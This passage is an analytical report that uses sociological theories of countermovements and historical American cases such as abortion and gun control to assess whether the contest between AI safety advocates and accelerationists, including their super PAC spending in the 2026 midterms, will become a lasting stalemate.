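# Historical movement–countermovement pairs as analogies for AI safety and accelerationism

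## The AI contest and the idea of a countermovement

A countermovement is an organised opposition to a social movement. One often forms when a movement starts to win, because other people then see what they might lose, and the two sides can go on fighting for decades. The American conflict over abortion has followed this pattern since the early 1970s. A newer conflict, over artificial intelligence, looks similar. Some people want governments to limit, oversee or pause work on the most advanced AI systems because they fear severe or catastrophic harm. Others want companies to build those systems as fast as possible and with few restrictions. Both camps now have organisations, money and allies in government. Earlier American conflicts offer some evidence on whether such fights tend to end or become long standoffs.

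### Movements and countermovements

*Modern protest politics* (Giugni, 2001) defines social protest as ordinary people acting together to defend threatened collective interests or identities, or to promote new ones. A social movement is such protest sustained over time by many people and organisations, usually without a single leader. An interest group is a standing organisation, such as a trade association or a union, that lobbies officials through established channels on behalf of its members or funders. The two overlap, as *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg, 2024) shows in its account of the abortion rights group NARAL. Before 1973, NARAL worked in coalition with women's liberation, religious and medical groups. Afterwards it became more professional and better suited to lobbying and lawsuits, so it worked much like an interest group while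 remaining part of a movement.

In a 1996 article, *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, Staggenborg and the sociologist David Meyer defined a countermovement as a network of individuals and organisations that shares many of the concerns of the movement it opposes, makes competing claims on the state, and competes for the attention of the press and the public. This definition excludes a company that merely ignores protesters, and a lone lobbyist, who may want the same result as a countermovement but has no network.

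Suppose parents campaign to close the street outside a school to cars. Shopkeepers and commuters then form a group to keep it open, and they petition the same council and write to the same newspaper as the parents. The parents are a small movement, and their opponents are a countermovement. The local chamber of commerce, which already pays someone to meet councillors every month, is an interest group that may join in.

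Political opportunity means the features of the political setting that make collective action more or less promising. Almeida (2019) lists its core dimensions as conflict among elites, access to institutions, changing electoral alignments, outside allies and declining repression. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, repeats a warning that the concept could become "a sponge" for everything around a movement. It therefore explains a result only where one can identify the opportunity independently of that result.

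A venue is an institution where the two sides can fight, such as a court, a state legislature, Congress or an election. *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, which analyses events that the *New York Times* reported between 1959 and 1996, treats the choice of venue as separate from the choice of tactics and of demands. A side that loses in one venue can therefore take the same demand to another, as the shopkeepers might go to court after losing in the council.

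A critical event is a ruling, disaster, law or disclosure that changes the prospects of both sides. The standard example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion nationwide. The decision was the abortion rights movement's great victory, but Staggenborg shows that the impetus to organise then shifted to its opponents.

### The two camps

The AI safety movement grew out of a small community of researchers, writers and donors, many of them around San Francisco. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 report from the AI policy news site Transformer, describes the movement's close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning and that steered people and money into early safety research. Today the AI safety movement includes research and advocacy organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute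 (MIRI) and the Center for AI Safety, protest groups such as PauseAI, and employees of AI companies. One of those companies, Anthropic, helps finance the movement's election campaigns.

The AI safety movement's central demand is restraint until people can understand and control the systems they build. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) lists the policies that follow from this demand: licences for developers of the most advanced models, compulsory audits before release, and an international regime to coordinate safety standards. Others in the movement ask for a complete pause. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that safety advocates disagree over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities or to keep the developers they consider most responsible in the lead. In this dispute, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to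 the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies and that "humanists" should lead instead.

For most of its history, the AI safety camp avoided mass protest. Its members took jobs in laboratories, governments and think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) calls the "inside game". Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of political opportunity in American cities, which Meyer recounts, found that riots were most likely where city government was partly open and partly closed to citizens. Where access was wide, people used it and had less need to protest. Safety advocates had unusually good access, which may be one reason they avoided protest. Temperament may also matter, since the head of PauseAI's American branch has said that people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting.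 Even so, some of the best-known insiders have lately turned to the public. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at a rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Accelerationism is the view that AI should advance as fast as possible with few restrictions, together with the organised effort to make that view policy. Its best-known statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023. In the field guide *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) sorts AI politics into six groups, calls this one the "Tech Right" and names Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its largest political donors. The camp favours light oversight, voluntary industry standards and one federal law that would override state rules. It has sympathisers in the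 Trump administration, and whether it amounts to a movement, an industry lobby or simply government policy is disputed.

Each camp claims that the other's approach would do extreme harm. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-like text from each of three groups, looking at the future each describes and how much power it leaves to human choice. In its text, MIRI argues that a machine that surpasses human intelligence will pursue goals at odds with human welfare and will disempower and wipe out humanity, perhaps only as a side effect. Andreessen's manifesto presents technology as the answer to every material problem and stagnation, fear and overregulation as the danger. He holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and accelerationists add that regulation would give China an advantage. One text per camp is thin evidence of what ordinary supporters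 think, but the texts do show why compromise is hard for anyone who takes either one literally, since even a small delay or a small risk would then threaten enormous harm.

Each side also doubts the other's good faith. Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" with "dark money" behind it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, blames industry insiders and political groups for spreading the claim that the warnings are a paid influence campaign. Johnston writes as a partisan, but concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Both sides clearly have money. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the safety camp's political action committees had become a major source of campaign funds.

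A third camp belongs to neither side and cares most about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which supplied the third text in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, wants marginalised communities to have the right to refuse harmful systems. Tran places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in a neighbouring group of "skeptics", who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread at a pace society can influence. These critics often want regulation, which brings them close to the safety camp on particular bills, but unlike that camp they think talk of extinction distracts from real injuries. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, rejects the picture of two opposing sides altogether and describes a range of competing voices instead, which represents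 opinion more fairly. The pair remains useful for a narrower purpose, because the safety and accelerationist camps make directly opposed demands on the state about the speed and freedom of AI development.

### From ChatGPT to the 2026 midterms

The contest took its present form within about four years. Tran and Transformer describe most of the steps up to 2025.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which brings generative AI to a mass public.
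- March 2023: Leading researchers and executives call for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that includes transparency requirements for AI developers, two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto appears.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and audits and made developers liable for harms.
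- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order.
- July 2025: The Senate strips a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill.
- August 2025: Leading the Future, a network of accelerationist political committees, launches with more than $100 million.
- September 2026: Six AI companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
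- November 2026: Democrats win the midterm elections, and voters go against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But five weeks later, candidates who favoured regulation did well. Hiscott and Hendrycks caution that nobody knows how far AI affected the races for Congress. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but larger shares named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living.

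### Two meanings of stalemate

People who predict a stalemate over AI may mean that the conflict will persist or that policy will not change. The conflict over abortion has persisted while policy has changed repeatedly. Both movements have been active for half a century. In that time the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, allowed the states important restrictions in 1989 and 1992, and overturned *Roe* in 2022. Many states then imposed severe restrictions, while voters in Ohio added protection for abortion to their state constitution. A movement can also collapse while policy stays the same, in which case the conflict ends because that movement has lost.

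A durable stalemate here means a conflict lasting at least ten years in which both sides stay organised and neither wins its central demand irreversibly. Policy may change a great deal, as long as the losing side keeps a realistic chance of undoing the change. The conflict over abortion meets this definition. The AI contest is too recent to meet it, and if it began with the pause letter of March 2023, it cannot do so before 2033.

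AI policy has so far kept changing. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. A year after the veto of SB 1047, California adopted a milder law, SB 53, with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, which Tran reads as a compromise among accelerationists, safety advocates and skeptics. Tran also observes that governments answered the pause letter with summits, statements and frameworks but few enforceable actions, while companies released ever larger models. Because AI development continues unless someone stops it, a deadlocked legislature would give accelerationists much of what they want.

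This report examines whether the causes that kept earlier American movements and countermovements fighting for a decade or more are also present in the dispute over AI, and where the differences are too large to draw conclusions from the earlier cases. The evidence comes from four pairs, each of which bears on a different cause.

The abortion conflict tests whether opposed moral values, once aligned with party loyalty, can sustain a fight no matter how often each side wins or loses. Environmentalism faced a different kind of opponent, Wise Use, a coalition of the late 1980s and 1990s that resisted federal limits on the use of western land. That case tests whether industry money has a more lasting political effect when it is combined with a real local grievance.

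Tobacco companies fought health advocates with front groups, which the industry funded and directed but presented as independent, and with preemption, the use of state or federal law to bar stricter local rules. Their record is useful for judging how long an industry can delay regulation by these means while evidence of harm grows. In the early 1980s, the nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan, whose slogan was "peace through strength", opposed it. The freeze is useful for examining whether a government that opposes a movement can end the contest early by granting some of its demands.

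## What keeps two opposing movements in conflict

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's 1996 article defines the countermovement and offers a theory of why countermovements form and why the resulting conflicts can last for decades. *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of some thirty years of research, lists the article as one of four founding studies of the subject, along with those by Tahi Mottl (1980), Clarence Lo (1982), and Mayer Zald and Bert Useem (1987). Meyer and Staggenborg drew many of their conclusions from the American abortion conflict, and other researchers have since tested or corrected some of them using other cases.

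### How a countermovement forms

Meyer and Staggenborg give three conditions that promote the rise of a countermovement: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help the opponents organise. Simin Fadaee sets out these conditions in a chapter of *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014).

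A movement can succeed without winning outright, for example by putting its issue on the public agenda, attracting the press or influencing a bill. In the example of the school street, the shopkeepers have little reason to organise while the council ignores the parents. They have more reason once the local newspaper takes up the parents' campaign, and more still when the council schedules a vote. Zald and Useem add that a successful movement has a "demonstration effect", because it shows its opponents that collective action works.

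Opponents usually hold their beliefs before they organise. In *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, Zald (1979) calls people who share an objection but have not yet acted on it a "latent countermovement". Many Americans and their churches opposed abortion long before 1973, and the gains of the abortion rights movement turned that opposition into an active campaign.

Every threat produces some resistance, but broader issues produce more. A campaign to protect one stretch of forest alarms few people beyond those who want to log it. Opponents can recruit far more widely when the dispute seems to concern family, prosperity or freedom. Meyer and Staggenborg therefore argue that a sustained countermovement is more likely when opponents can portray the conflict as one of "larger value cleavages in society". Doing so takes some skill. The shopkeepers could complain about lost parking,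 or they could tell every driver in town that the council is taking away their freedom to use the roads.

The threatened interests are often economic, as Richard Gale wrote in 1986, and people with such interests tend to have money and access to officials. They may pay for a countermovement if they think it could reverse a trend they dislike. They may also just hire a lobbyist, in which case the movement has opponents but no countermovement. Brulle and Aronczyk, who quote Gale in *Environmental Countermovements* (2019), argue against treating even a well-funded opposition as a single body. They describe the opponents of climate policy as loosely coordinated groups that work in different arenas and plan over different periods.

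Money and a clear threat are sometimes not enough to create a countermovement. Meyer and Staggenborg give the example of the American campaign to restrict smoking in public places. Tobacco companies tried to organise a countermovement, but many smokers supported the restrictions, and opposition among citizens stayed weak and scattered. Some sociologists call a movement with wide support a "consensus movement" and expect it to meet little organised resistance.

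Even a consensus movement can provoke opposition if it widens its target. Vidomus reports Jocelyn Crowley's study of the movement against domestic violence, which at one stage treated all men in divorce proceedings as potential abusers. A fathers' rights movement then organised against it, arguing mainly that the activists had defined potential abusers too broadly.

Some quantitative evidence supports the conditions of success and threat. Reynolds-Stenson and Earl (2018) found that counterprotests are relatively uncommon, and that the threat and strength of the initial movement explain when they happen. Counterprotests were also more likely after recent police repression, so opponents seem to respond to the conduct of the state as well as to the movement. A counterprotest is much less than a countermovement, since the crowd may gather only once, but the result still fits the claim that weak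 movements attract little organised opposition.

### Why the conflict continues

Meyer and Staggenborg expect conflict between two organised movements to last where the state enables challengers without satisfying them. Their reasoning extends Peter Eisinger's finding that riots were most likely in cities with partly open political systems. *Changing Political Opportunity*, a study of the antirape movement, explains that lobbying and elections are more direct and less risky than protest where people have good access to government. People who expect only refusal or punishment have little reason to try anything.

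A state can keep two opposing movements in this middle position by giving both hearings, access to the courts and partial laws while denying each its full demand. Suppose the council closes the school street for one hour each morning. The parents now have proof that pressure works, and they still want the rest of the day. The shopkeepers have lost that hour, but another council vote could restore it.

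Divided authority helps sustain conflict because a side that loses before one authority can turn to another. Meyer and Staggenborg argue that conflicts between opposing movements arise and persist more readily in federal countries such as the United States, Canada and Germany, where levels of government can compete with one another, than in unitary ones such as France and Italy. Each side may even have the support of part of the state. Zald points out that at the height of the civil rights movement in the American South, national authorities favoured the movement while local authorities favoured its opponents.

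Samuel Peleg disputed the importance of federalism in a study of two Israeli movements: Gush Emunim, which promoted Jewish settlement in the occupied territories, and Peace Now, which opposed it. The conflict arose even though Israel has a unitary government, and Peleg concluded that a deep division in society matters much more than a division of power within the state. The Israeli case shows that such a conflict can start without federalism, but not that federalism makes no difference. Purely American cases cannot show that either, since every American movement works within the same federal system.

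When there are several venues, each side also feels pressure to follow its opponent between them. Meyer and Staggenborg call two movements tightly coupled when the agenda, tactics and venues of one depend heavily on what the other does. If opponents go to court and nobody answers them, they may win by default, so a movement has to find lawyers even if its members would rather hold rallies. Each venue has its own rules, so the movement also has to change its organisation. Such changes can help a movement last, as professionalising helped NARAL, according to Staggenborg.

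Opposing movements influence each other more at some times than at others. Vidomus summarises later work on abortion politics in which Meyer and Staggenborg found that the side with the advantage sets the focus of the conflict and the terms in which people discuss it. During long periods without major victories or critical events, the two sides develop their demands and arguments fairly independently.

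Critical events bring opposing movements back into direct contact. A court ruling, for example, can change each side's allies, the kind of organisation it needs and where the two fight. Zald compares opposing movements to nations at war, one of which may be stronger at sea and the other on land, and argues that the result of one battle determines the place of the next. After the abortion rights movement won in the Supreme Court, its opponents turned to the question of federal funding. Zald admits that the comparison is limited because movements are more loosely organised than armies, many use only persuasion, and the state can arbitrate between them, whereas major powers at war have no such third party.

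Peleg doubted that a movement could ever safely abandon one venue for another. Vidomus thinks this criticism of Meyer and Staggenborg is unfair, because they expect organisers to leave a venue only when it already favours them completely and allies inside it will do their work. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of cases. Peleg studied two evenly matched movements with no allies in the state, so neither could leave a venue and rely on allies there to protect its interests.

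An organised opponent also keeps a movement from relaxing, but the movement may spend its time reacting and lose the ability to set its own agenda. Tina Fetner found something similar in the American lesbian and gay movement. Christian activists' campaigns against it gave it new opportunities to mobilise, but only on the issues under attack.

After enough years of conflict, it matters little which side came first. Meyer and Staggenborg prefer to call the two sides "opposing movements" at that stage. Regina Werum and Bill Winders found that, in American disputes over gay rights between 1974 and 1999, supporters moved towards the centre of political power, while opponents lost ground there and relied more on popular initiatives such as local referendums. By then the opponents, supposedly the countermovement, were in many ways the outsiders.

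### Why winning can weaken the winner

A movement that wins a policy change often finds it harder to keep its supporters active, because the danger that brought in volunteers and donations has receded and the coalition has lost its shared goal. Its opponents, meanwhile, have a specific loss to reverse. Staggenborg finds both effects in the abortion conflict. The goal of overturning *Roe* united the anti-abortion movement for almost fifty years, and when the movement achieved it in 2022, its members disagreed about what to do next.

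Movement leaders know that threats help sustain a movement. When the Supreme Court declined to overturn *Roe* in 1992 but allowed restrictions such as a 24-hour waiting period, both sides of the abortion conflict eagerly declared that they had lost. Staggenborg adds that movements also need victories to keep going. A mix of partial wins and partial losses on both sides is therefore most likely to preserve both movements.

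In Zald's account, a movement that wins either captures the authorities or changes the premises on which they make decisions. Its opponents then have less official help and less legitimacy, and they must find new targets. The winning movement can lose supporters without losing power, as long as officials go on defending its law.

Very large victories may provoke less resistance than moderate ones. Zald and Useem argued that a crushing victory produces no countermovement because opponents see no hope of reversing it, although such victories are rare. If they are right, backlash should be greatest when a victory is large enough to frighten opponents but still looks reversible.

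Growth on one side does not automatically produce growth on the other. Zald found the idea of a spiral attractive but too simple, since a strong opponent can also cause despair. Hager, Hensel and colleagues tested part of the idea in two field experiments in Germany, reported in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*. Before two protests that faced counterprotests, they gave supporters of a left-leaning and a right-leaning movement either low or high official estimates of the turnout on each side. The size of the opposing group had no effect on the supporters. The experiments concern the decision to attend one event, so they cannot rule out escalation over several years. They suggest that a large opposing crowd is a weak motive by itself, and that a concrete loss, such as a new law, may matter more.

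Early victories can also teach opponents how to resist. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen compared three campaigns against animal experiments. The protesters had similar resources and tactics in each. In the first phase of the conflict, protesters stopped the experiments completely, but later campaigns found this increasingly hard, and some research institutions kept all their experiments. Government hardly intervened. Jasper and Poulsen attribute the difference to growing organisation among the targeted institutions, which shared information and helped one another hide weaknesses and avoid blunders such as arrogant public statements.

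The Knights of Labor, an American workers' organisation of the late nineteenth century, fared worse. It grew quickly and made rapid gains, but employers organised against it so strongly that it collapsed. An early victory can therefore lead to a long conflict or a quick defeat, depending on whether the movement can adapt to the opponents it has provoked.

### Earlier theories and later revisions

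The older theories describe what a countermovement is more than how it interacts with its opponent. Mottl defined it as a conscious, collective and organised attempt to resist or reverse social change, and thought it usually defended people of higher status against challenges from below. Mottl also described four phases. Opponents of a change first resist through elections and inside institutions. They begin open protest when the change looks inevitable, and become militant if the authorities block them. Finally, they return to institutions if they have succeeded, or continue to resist openly if the authorities suppress them.

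Lo objected that Mottl's definition was too wide. It would count environmentalists who resist air pollution as a countermovement, since pollution is also a social change. And countermovements often demand changes of their own. Lo therefore defined a countermovement as a movement that mobilises against another movement. He also stressed that government is an active participant, because it can give one side resources, legitimacy or even leaders.

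Zald and Useem came closest to the later theory. They called the interaction "a sometimes loosely coupled tango of mobilization and demobilization" and described how each side tries to make the other's work harder by collecting damaging information, cutting off its money or attacking its moral standing. They also noticed that companies and governments cannot easily sponsor disruptive protest, because companies answer to shareholders and governments answer to voters. A sponsored countermovement therefore tends to use milder methods unless it is decentralised enough for its sponsors to disown what it does.

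Meyer and Staggenborg's main addition was that opposing movements change each other's political opportunities. Most earlier work on opportunity considered only whether the state was open or closed to a movement. A new law restricting abortion, for instance, creates a threat that the abortion rights movement can organise around and gives it a statute to challenge in court. This interaction explains better than Mottl's phases why a conflict can continue with no natural end.

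The two authors returned to the subject in "Understanding countermovements", the first theoretical chapter of the *Handbook of Anti-Environmentalism*, which the Climate Social Science Network announced in March 2022. Anti-environmentalism is a hard test for their theory. The abortion conflict had committed volunteers on both sides, whereas opponents of environmental policy often depend on industry, so powerful allies, one of the theory's conditions, have to explain more. Staggenborg's 2024 article on abortion keeps critical events and changes of venue from the original theory. It explains continued mobilisation mainly through each side's strategies and tactics, which depend strongly on what the opponent does, and emphasises coalition-building.

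### Unequal resources in the conflict over guns

Theories of countermovements have generally assumed that opposing movements grow and decline roughly together, as one might expect if each responds to the other's gains. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (Laschever and Meyer, 2021) tested this assumption on American gun policy. Meyer, a sociologist, helped write the 1996 theory, so the study partly corrects his own work.

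Laschever and Meyer followed 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. They combined data on the groups' capacity with news accounts, government records and public opinion polls. Both sides grew during policy fights and after focusing events, which are events that suddenly draw attention to an issue, such as mass shootings. This fits the older theory. But the gun rights movement, which had more stable revenue, kept growing for longer. Its financial advantages made it far less dependent on moments of public attention.

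After a shooting, groups on both sides may receive donations. A year later, when public attention has faded, a group that depends on occasional donors may have to lay off the people it hired, while a group with a steady income can keep its lobbyists and contacts for the next legislative session. These differences could add up over several decades, even if both sides respond to each shooting with equal energy.

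Stable revenue may partly result from members' commitment and also help to sustain it, since people who care deeply about guns may pay their dues every year. The study covers only one issue in one country. Still, seventy years of data on 55 groups support a claim about resources better than the history of a single campaign would.

The finding also implies that two movements can be in a stalemate without being equally strong. A weaker movement can survive for a long time if events revive it often enough, even if its richer opponent wins most of the decisions between those events.

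### A checklist for lasting conflict

In research on how people argue about social problems, Peter Ibarra and John Kitsuse distinguished opponents who admit that a problem exists but reject the proposed solution from opponents who deny the problem. Vidomus applies the distinction to opposing movements and sees more room for compromise in disputes over solutions. The table below adds this distinction to the conditions from Meyer and Staggenborg, Zald and Useem, and Laschever and Meyer.

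| Question | Conflict is likely to last if | Conflict is likely to end if |
|---|---|---|
| How broad are the stakes? | Opponents can present the issue as a clash over values such as family or freedom | The issue stays narrow, or most of the people it restricts accept the change |
| How do officials treat the two sides? | Both sides get a hearing and partial concessions | Officials grant one side's central demand and defend it, or shut one side out |
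| How many venues are there? | Several bodies have real power, so the loser can try another | One body decides, and its decision is final |
| How complete are the victories? | Both sides win sometimes and regard their losses as reversible | One side wins so completely that the other loses hope |
| Do critical events recur? | New events keep renewing the threat to one side or both | Public attention fades and nothing revives it |
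| How secure are money and allies? | Both sides can pay their staff between events | One side loses its income or its powerful allies |
| What do the sides disagree about? | Whether the problem exists at all | Only how to solve it |

Nobody has established how much weight each question deserves. The right-hand column also has less evidence behind it than the middle one, since Vidomus lists the collapse of countermovements among the topics researchers have neglected.

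Most of the factors in the case of guns point towards lasting conflict. The National Rifle Association, the best-known gun rights group, describes its members as fighters for freedom and compares them to the civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s, which makes the stakes seem much broader than the rules for buying a weapon. Congress, the state legislatures and the courts all make decisions about guns, and both sides have had partial victories. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 but let the ban expire in 2004. In 2008 the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a gun for self-defence but left room for regulation. Mass shootings also keep bringing the issue back to public attention.

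Two movements that agree a problem exists may still have little room for compromise if they disagree about its cause. Gun rights advocates, for example, agree that shootings are a serious problem, but they blame criminals rather than the supply of guns, so they reject most of the solutions that gun control groups propose.

Money is the main reason to think the conflict over gun control could end. Gun control groups depend more on public attention than their opponents do, and several years without a shocking event might leave them too small to contest the issue. The conflict would then end without a change in the law, because only one side would still be organised.

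## Whether accelerationism is a movement, an industry lobby or government policy

How long the contest over AI lasts depends partly on whether the AI safety movement is opposing a movement, an industry lobby or a government policy. Committed supporters can keep a movement going through decades of defeat, as opponents of abortion did after *Roe*. A lobby doesn't need committed supporters, but it shrinks when its funders stop expecting a return. A government policy may end with the next presidential election. Accelerationism has features of all three, so choosing a historical comparison starts with deciding which of them matters most.

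### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

Accelerationism about AI began as an online subculture. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc). The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Jezos later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and start-up founder. The name e/acc mocks effective altruism, which its supporters regard as an adversary, along with AI safety.

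Drawing on thermodynamics, the founders argue that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy, and that people should help this process instead of trying to control it centrally. An obvious objection is that a natural tendency may not be good. Most followers seem to care more about the practical advice, which is to build things and learn from the results. They call people who prefer caution "decels", short for decelerationists. The founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which one of them calls "reliability engineering", but they do not want fear to guide it.

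Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience with his manifesto of October 2023. It names Jezos and a second e/acc founder, Bayeslord, among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Its list of enemies includes existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle (the rule that people should hold back a new technology until there is good evidence it is safe). Andreessen thus turned a dispute about testing AI models into one about progress and stagnation. Meyer and Staggenborg would expect such a broad clash of values to help a countermovement recruit.

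There is little sign that e/acc recruited many people. The New Atlantis names Andreessen, the start-up investor Garry Tan and several company founders as sympathisers, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. An informal Twitter poll found supporters split about evenly between left and right. But adding a label to a profile takes little effort, and no reliable count of e/acc's adherents seems to exist. There is also no public record of local chapters, dues or regular protests that would show sustained action by many people, whereas PauseAI does hold protests, though small ones. On this evidence e/acc was at most a small movement, and its main political effect was to give a few very rich people a philosophy and a vocabulary.

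### Leading the Future and its rivals

Some of those people then built Leading the Future, the accelerationists' network of super PACs. A super PAC is an American committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue ads.

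The network's money comes from a few people. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the largest donors. The Texas Tribune (2026) adds Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. By June 2026 the network had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million, according to KERA News (2026), so the $100 million it advertised at launch probably included pledges.

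Its strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how an industry gathers a very large fund to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward friendly candidates in both parties. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but a costly defeat would send a message to other politicians.

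Supporters of regulation have copied the method. Public First, a network launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. This condition has limited force, because the gift can free up other donations for elections. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, is backed by technology workers and combines AI safety with workers' rights.

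At the end of June, the industry side had far more cash than the safety side. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future held $31.5 million after sending $20 million to its two arms. Public First's three super PACs and Guardrails Alliance together held about $2.5 million. These filings leave out any money Public First Action held, and safety groups had also just spent heavily on one race.

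### What the money achieved in 2026

That race was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million, almost twice as much, supporting him. Bores lost, which gave Leading the Future an example to warn other politicians, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted stronger safeguards.

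Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and jobs. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

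The two AI camps opposed each other directly in North Carolina. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout through her primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, which the Democrat Don Davis won. Public First had mixed results. It opposed Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost, but it had also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost in November. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports these figures. It also counts nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, but that total combines crypto money with money from both AI camps, so it does not measure Leading the Future’s results alone.

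Super PACs can also report high win rates without having changed any results. Fairshake claimed success in about 92% of its races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would raise its win rate in the same way.

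The losses do not prove that AI money hurt the candidates who received it. Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most Republicans in close races lost whichever AI network had backed them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits Democratic victories to voters' anger about data centres, while Hiscott and Hendrycks are more cautious about AI's effect on congressional races. The results do weaken the threat of AI spending. A politician who expects an AI super PAC to end careers may give way before it spends a dollar, and after November politicians had less reason to expect that. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to try again.

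*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that presented Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned only technology investment to "defeat China". A movement normally tries to persuade people of its cause, but Leading the Future tried to elect friendly politicians while saying little about why it wanted them, as lobbies typically do. By the same standard, Public First is a lobby. Guardrails Alliance behaved more like a movement organisation because it openly attacked candidates over AI.

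### When the executive shares the aim

The Trump administration wants much of what accelerationists want. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia openly defied the White House, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a June contest for a seat in the state Senate.

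With an ally in the White House, accelerationists no longer have to persuade the public to influence federal agencies, so they have less reason to organise a mass following. They can concentrate on the places where they still lose, chiefly the states and Congress. The AI safety movement now faces an opponent that can issue orders and withhold federal money as well as argue. Its best opportunities are where the president has least control. Fiefia's survival suggests that such opportunities exist even in a strongly Republican state, though one local race is not enough to tell how common they are.

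Calling accelerationism government policy still leaves too much out. Both e/acc and Andreessen's manifesto appeared while Joe Biden was president. Leading the Future spends money to elect Democrats as well as Republicans, presumably because its donors want allies in office after Trump leaves. The Trump administration also does not always follow the accelerationist line. Its voluntary accord with AI companies includes outside audits, which e/acc's founders are unlikely to have made a priority. Current policy gives accelerationism power, but the people and money behind the movement would remain if that policy changed.

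### How the nuclear industry became a movement

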